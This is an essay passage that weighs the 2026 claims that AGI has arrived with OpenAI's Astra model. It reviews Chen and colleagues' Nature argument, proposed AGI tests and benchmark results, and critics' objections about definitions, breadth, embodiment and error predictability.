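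The words "a human" could mean an individual or humanity as a whole. No individual can do almost everything that humanity can, so if a machine had to match humanity as a whole, no individual would be generally intelligent by the same standard. Chen compares machines with individuals. He told Erika Johnson, who reported on the argument for the University of California, that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too."

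Chen and colleagues also list four things that general intelligence does not require. It need not be perfect, since experts make mistakes even in their own fields. It need not cover every task, since humans have general intelligence but couldn't control eight arms independently as an octopus does. It need not work the way a human brain does, and it need not exceed human ability, which would be superintelligence. Most critics could accept all four points, though some question how much a machine can differ from a brain and still be generally intelligent.

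As evidence, Chen and colleagues describe three tiers of achievement, which ZDNet Korea illustrates with examples. At the Turing-test level, a system passes school exams, holds an adequate conversation and does simple reasoning. At the expert level, it wins gold medals in international olympiads, solves doctoral problems in several fields, writes and fixes complex code, and speaks dozens of languages. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary discoveries and consistently beats the best experts in many fields. Chen and colleagues say current models have reached the first two tiers, and that we shouldn't demand the third because hardly any human reaches it.

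Some people who argue that existing systems qualify treat each test result as evidence and say that the evidence adds up. How quickly it adds up depends on whether the results are independent. Suppose a machine without general intelligence has a one in three chance of passing each of five exams that a generally intelligent machine would certainly pass. If the chances are independent, passing all five is 243 times as likely with general intelligence as without it. But if a machine without general intelligence would pass either all five or none, depending on whether it had a shortcut such as training on a vast number of old exam papers, then passing all five is only three times as likely with general intelligence, and the last four exams add no evidence.

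The order of the tiers is also based on human abilities. Someone who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly plan a trip, but IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that the abilities of AI systems "aren't bundled in the same way". A machine could therefore reach the expert tier in some subjects and still have gaps in the tier below.

### Parrots, pillows and the Oracle of Delphi

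Chen and colleagues answer ten objections. One is that language models are "stochastic parrots" that recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. They reply that models have solved unpublished mathematics problems, and that training a model to write code can improve its reasoning on other subjects. They complain that critics respond to each success by predicting failure at the next step. This seems to be one of their better replies, because the failure that critics predicted did not happen. If critics now ask for a discovery like Einstein's theory of relativity, almost no human would qualify.

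Another objection is that language models have no model of the world. Chen and colleagues answer that having one only requires being able to say what would happen if things were different. A current model can say, for example, that a glass dropped on a tiled floor will probably break and a pillow won't. Ali Hasan, a reader of Daily Nous, objects that this assumes Searle was wrong without arguing against him. As a practical test, however, the definition is stricter than it looks. The network that learned New York taxi routes did badly on this kind of "what if" question when researchers closed a few streets.

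Chen and colleagues accept that current models don't set their own goals, and that even AI agents usually start work only when a user gives them a task. But they deny that intelligence requires this, and compare the models to an Oracle of Delphi that answers every question accurately. Will Conner, another reader, thinks they dismiss the requirement too quickly. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and carry knowledge from one domain to another. OpenAI's charter also defines AGI as "highly autonomous" systems, so an oracle could be an AGI according to Chen and colleagues but not under OpenAI's definition.

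They are also unpersuaded by the objection that models need far more data than children do. They say that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is as good as one who took a year. That is true of chess, but if both players took up an unfamiliar game, most of us would bet on the one who had learned faster. Chollet would say that intelligence means this speed of learning. In Musser's article, the AI researcher Joscha Bach similarly says that a truly intelligent system should be more compact than us, have read far less and still learn better.

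ZDNet Korea contrasts the Nature argument with a March 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce human-level AI. The survey is weaker evidence against Chen and colleagues than it may seem, because it predates the models they were defending and because respondents were judging a route to AGI, not whether existing systems had reached it.

### Two announcements in September 2026

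The next prominent claims came from people who sell AI systems and chips. Shortly before OpenAI announced Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that we were now in "the AGI era", and that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". The second statement is a prediction about people's opinions, and it could come true even if they all had different thresholds. According to Information Age, Brockman also told journalists that people might look back and say AGI was created at about this time, perhaps with this model.

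On September 6, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived with Astra. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, writes that Huang had told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that AGI had already been achieved. According to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Huang defined AGI in March as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but did not mention this benchmark in his September post. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that this ability is hypothetical until someone sees an AI agent, or one person using an AI model, build such a business.

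The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Brockman celebrated Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 and emphasised its skill at using a computer, but didn't say either was enough for AGI. His colleague Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but also suggested it was "sort of" here or at least close.

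Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang did, since Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, largely because of demand for AI. That is a reason to check his claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Marcus also has a stake, as a well-known sceptic with a public bet on what AI will be able to do.

The economist Basil Halperin suggests looking at interest rates. If investors expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, real interest rates should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth, so growth of 10% a year would mean real rates near 10%. Rates are far below that, and Astra's release barely changed them. This is useful evidence about what investors expect AI to do to the economy, but not about generality, because an AGI that cost more to run than a human worker might hardly affect growth.

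### Astra and the proposed tests

Nobody had named a test, so the AGI Society, which supports research on AGI, compared Astra against the tests that researchers had proposed. It concluded that no test is generally accepted.

Astra has done very well on some recent benchmarks. The society quotes OpenAI's own figures: 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Astra scored 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very hard academic questions. Its strongest result on a test of learning is still its ARC-AGI-3 score.

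The society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game. This is reasonable if Astra can imitate people at least as well as they could, but nobody can be sure of that without running the test. The society also uses earlier evidence for the Lovelace Test, proposed by Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues, in which a machine must produce something that its designers can't explain by how they built it. That was difficult for hand-written programs but may be much too easy for language models, since Bergen says of their builders that "we do not understand why we were successful".

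The society says Astra has not been directly evaluated on some other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. Its list of proposals also includes the coffee test, the robot student, the employment test and the Piaget-MacGyver Room. In the last of these, a machine has to pass a test made from the objects in a room, and the machine's builders know the objects beforehand but not the test.

The table gives a published result for several well-known proposals and shows which system earned it.

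| Test | Result | System |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test, 15 minutes | Chosen as the human in 59% of games | GPT-5 |
| Ten domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 57% | GPT-5 |
| Remote Labor Index | 15.8% of projects | Claude Fable 5 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness | GPT-6 Astra |
| Coffee test | Kitchen chores through a robot, but no coffee | GPT-6 Astra |

Readers who treat the results column as a description of one machine will overestimate what that machine has shown. For example, within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and are the subject of a famous open problem. An internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and check it. The proof still needed independent scrutiny, and even if it is correct, the credit for finding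 it belongs to the internal model.

### Choosing the goalposts afterwards

Musser observes that AI researchers used to redraw the boundary between machines and humans after every advance to keep the two apart, and that AI companies are now trying to erase it. Both practices make it easy for people to reach the conclusion they already wanted.

Suppose researchers have proposed 20 tests whose results are independent, and a machine without general intelligence has a one in ten chance of passing each. It will pass at least one about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20), and its makers can then claim that the test it passed is the one that matters. A generally intelligent machine that passes each test nine times out of ten has the same 88% chance of failing at least one, so critics can usually point to a failure.

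People who claim AGI has arrived can also write a definition that suits the systems they have. Briggs's *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail* quotes the venture-capital firm Sequoia, which defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out". Sequoia admits that this won't settle any philosophical debates and that its example systems still fail. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* describes a first stage of AGI that works within a specific domain under close supervision, which many people would call a good narrow system. But Forrester published that description in an earlier forecast, so it can't have chosen the wording to fit Astra.

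Critics who withdraw a test after a machine passes it, as happened with chess, should be able to explain what was wrong with the test and accept the same objection to tests that machines still fail. Standards can also rise by accident. Roytburg presents Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks as a concrete version of what a well-educated adult can do. One of her examples is writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which Marcus and Brundage had put at the limit of what the most capable people can do.

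Their bet avoids most of these problems because they fixed the tasks and the threshold in December 2024, long before Astra. Marcus referred to the same criteria when he responded to Huang. He wants people who claim AGI has been achieved to say what they mean by it, and he seems clearly right about that. He doesn't dismiss Astra either. His first reaction, quoted in a forum post by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, was that multiple reports suggested it was "a genuine advance".

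### Whether there is one thing to measure

A better definition would not help if there is no single property to define. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that tests of Astra measure particular things, and that there is no stable definition of AGI to judge it against. OpenAI has described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asks which humans, at which tasks, and with which tools. The tiers in Nature have the same problem. Conversation, olympiad problems and revolutionary discoveries are progressively harder, but this doesn't show that they measure increasing amounts of a single property.

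She concludes from this that Astra has not achieved AGI. Her argument seems to support the weaker conclusion that nobody can yet say whether it has. If we don't know what the word means, we can't be confident that it doesn't apply. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) takes this view of the question in Nature. It calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities", so AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another.

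The deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun questions the assumption, usually shared by both sides, that human intelligence is general. He argued in December 2025 that people are highly specialised and fail to notice because they can hardly imagine the problems they can't solve. His example was the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible inputs. A yes-or-no visual task assigns an answer to each input, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) such tasks. If a brain has 10^14 connections and each takes 32 bits to describe, all possible brains of that size could together perform at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) of these tasks, a vanishingly small fraction.

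Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The calculation seems to refute only the idea that people can solve every possible problem. Nearly all of LeCun's tasks are arbitrary lists of answers, which no machine of a feasible size could handle either. In a passage that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran quotes on Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues consider it coherent to say that nobody has general intelligence, but set this view aside as too far from most discussions of AI. LeCun's point still matters when choosing tasks for a test, because a list of things that people do well covers only human specialities.

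Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would give up AGI as a research goal. In their 2025 paper *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, they argue that the shared term creates an illusion of consensus and makes bad science easier. They also warn of "generality debt", which builds up when researchers call a goal general but put off deciding which abilities they want and for whom. They recommend multiple, more specific goals instead.

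Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, has defended the term "AGI" by saying that a vague destination was still a clear direction from far away. This explains why the term was useful when every system was narrow, and why people argue about it so much now that systems are closer and a more precise definition is needed. It is a good defence of using the term in the past, but it also gives some support to Blili-Hamelin's advice for the present.

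### Is performance enough?

People who agreed on a list of tasks could still disagree about whether performance is enough, how broad a system's abilities must be, whether having a body matters, and whether strange mistakes disqualify a system.

Feser thinks no performance could be enough. He complains that the definition in Nature is circular if "cognitive" tasks are those that require intelligence. He also thinks it is too broad, because something that only imitated intelligence could satisfy it, just as a miner who defined gold as a yellow metal couldn't use that definition to rule out pyrite. For Feser, intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. He regards mathematics and science only as things that intelligence makes possible.

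Chen and colleagues could avoid the circular definition by listing the tasks. The comparison with gold may even help them, because people distinguish gold from pyrite by further testing. Gold is almost four times as dense, and it flattens under a hammer, whereas pyrite shatters. A harder test might expose imitation intelligence in the same way.

Feser's main argument, however, is about methods. We know that the magicians Penn and Teller aren't doing real magic, however good the trick, because we know they use ordinary means such as sleight of hand. He thinks we know something similar about computers, because they respond only to the physical form of symbols, not to their meaning. But a neuron responds to chemicals and voltages, so he also needs to explain why brains are different. Readers of his post asked whether there was anything computers could therefore never do. Another reader replied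 that this missed the point, because a machine would not understand what it was doing, however impressive it seemed. If Feser agrees, no experiment could change his mind, and he and Chen could make identical predictions about every future machine.

On Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin raises an objection that evidence could answer. He begins with the lookup-table machine, but his main point is that our judgments rely on background knowledge. A glance is usually enough to recognize real fruit in a grocery shop, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people had been making convincing fakes. Likewise, when a person answers well, we also know that they have a human brain. We lack that background knowledge about a computer, and it isn't bias to take this into account.

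Maudlin should become less doubtful if researchers find that large models solve problems by processes similar to ours, much as they found a representation of the board inside the network that played Othello. Chen and colleagues should become less confident if the "new" problems that models solved have close copies in the training data, or if the models do far worse on problems that are no harder but much less familiar.

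### How much breadth?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig gave the most generous answer in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Noema, 2023), arguing that the first large language models were broad enough to qualify. They compared those models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was far slower than today's machines but already general-purpose. Agüera y Arcas now suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, because predicting text well requires so much knowledge of the world that a user can ask the system to do almost anything. In people, other abilities can survive the loss of language, and some people with brain damage that has taken away their language can still play chess or do mathematics.

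Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, has a much stricter standard. He told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities, and that he was confident people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Goertzel's first complaint is weak, since an AGI doesn't need to do anything he can't. His second would matter more if ordinary people have creativity that Astra lacks.

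Memory is a harder case for those who think existing systems qualify. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, and it is unclear how much better its successors are without notes or other aids. David Duffy, commenting on Daily Nous, compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have severe trouble forming new memories. He doubts that such deficits rule out general intelligence. But people with Korsakoff's usually learned normally for decades before they fell ill, and many need help with everyday life.

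Giving a current model the tests that Burnell and colleagues propose could help answer this question. If the model beat the median adult on all ten faculties, Walsh would find it harder to identify his childish task. If it scored near the bottom in learning, even with ordinary aids, Chen and colleagues would have some trouble defending their view, because they use ordinary people as their clear cases of general intelligence and nearly all ordinary people can learn.

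### Does a body count?

Chen and colleagues say that critics demand a body only because of an "anthropocentric bias". They point out that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. The philosopher Daniel Story replies on Daily Nous that they chose the human standard themselves. If AGI means doing almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and controlling one's movements is a cognitive task, the alien may be intelligent without being an AGI.

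Conner thinks they have misunderstood the critics' demand. As he sees it, the critics claim that a general intelligence must receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, not that bodies are special in themselves. Hawking received such feedback and adapted to it throughout his life, and he had also moved around for about twenty years before his illness.

Experiments could test Conner's version. If models repeatedly failed the coffee test when directing a human helper, Chen and colleagues would have to consider whether the models lacked something people learn by acting. If models trained only on text, pictures and video passed it, there would be much less reason to think that intelligence needs a body. Neither result would answer Story, because someone would still have to decide whether controlling a hand is a cognitive task.

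### Mistakes that people would not make

Chen and colleagues don't think a model's false statements disqualify it, since people also have false memories and biases and often assert them confidently. Elisa Freschi, another philosopher who commented on Daily Nous, objects that a model's mistakes can be completely different from ours. Another commenter adds that a philosophy professor could say roughly where their knowledge ends, while a language model's errors are unpredictable.

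Strange mistakes alone don't show that a system lacks intelligence. People forget a telephone number within a minute, which would be strange for a computer, but nobody concludes that they aren't intelligent. Unpredictable mistakes are more serious because someone has to keep watching for them. Halperin asked GPT-5.6, a model older than Astra, to move his playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to "sit there babysitting it for three hours".

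Researchers can measure how predictable a model's mistakes are by having it give a confidence level with each answer. About nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be right. If this held even in unfamiliar subjects, the comparison with the professor would be much weaker. But if the model kept making random mistakes in tasks it seemed to have mastered, Chen and colleagues would have to give less weight to its olympiad medals, because a high score on one day would be a poor guide to its performance on the next.
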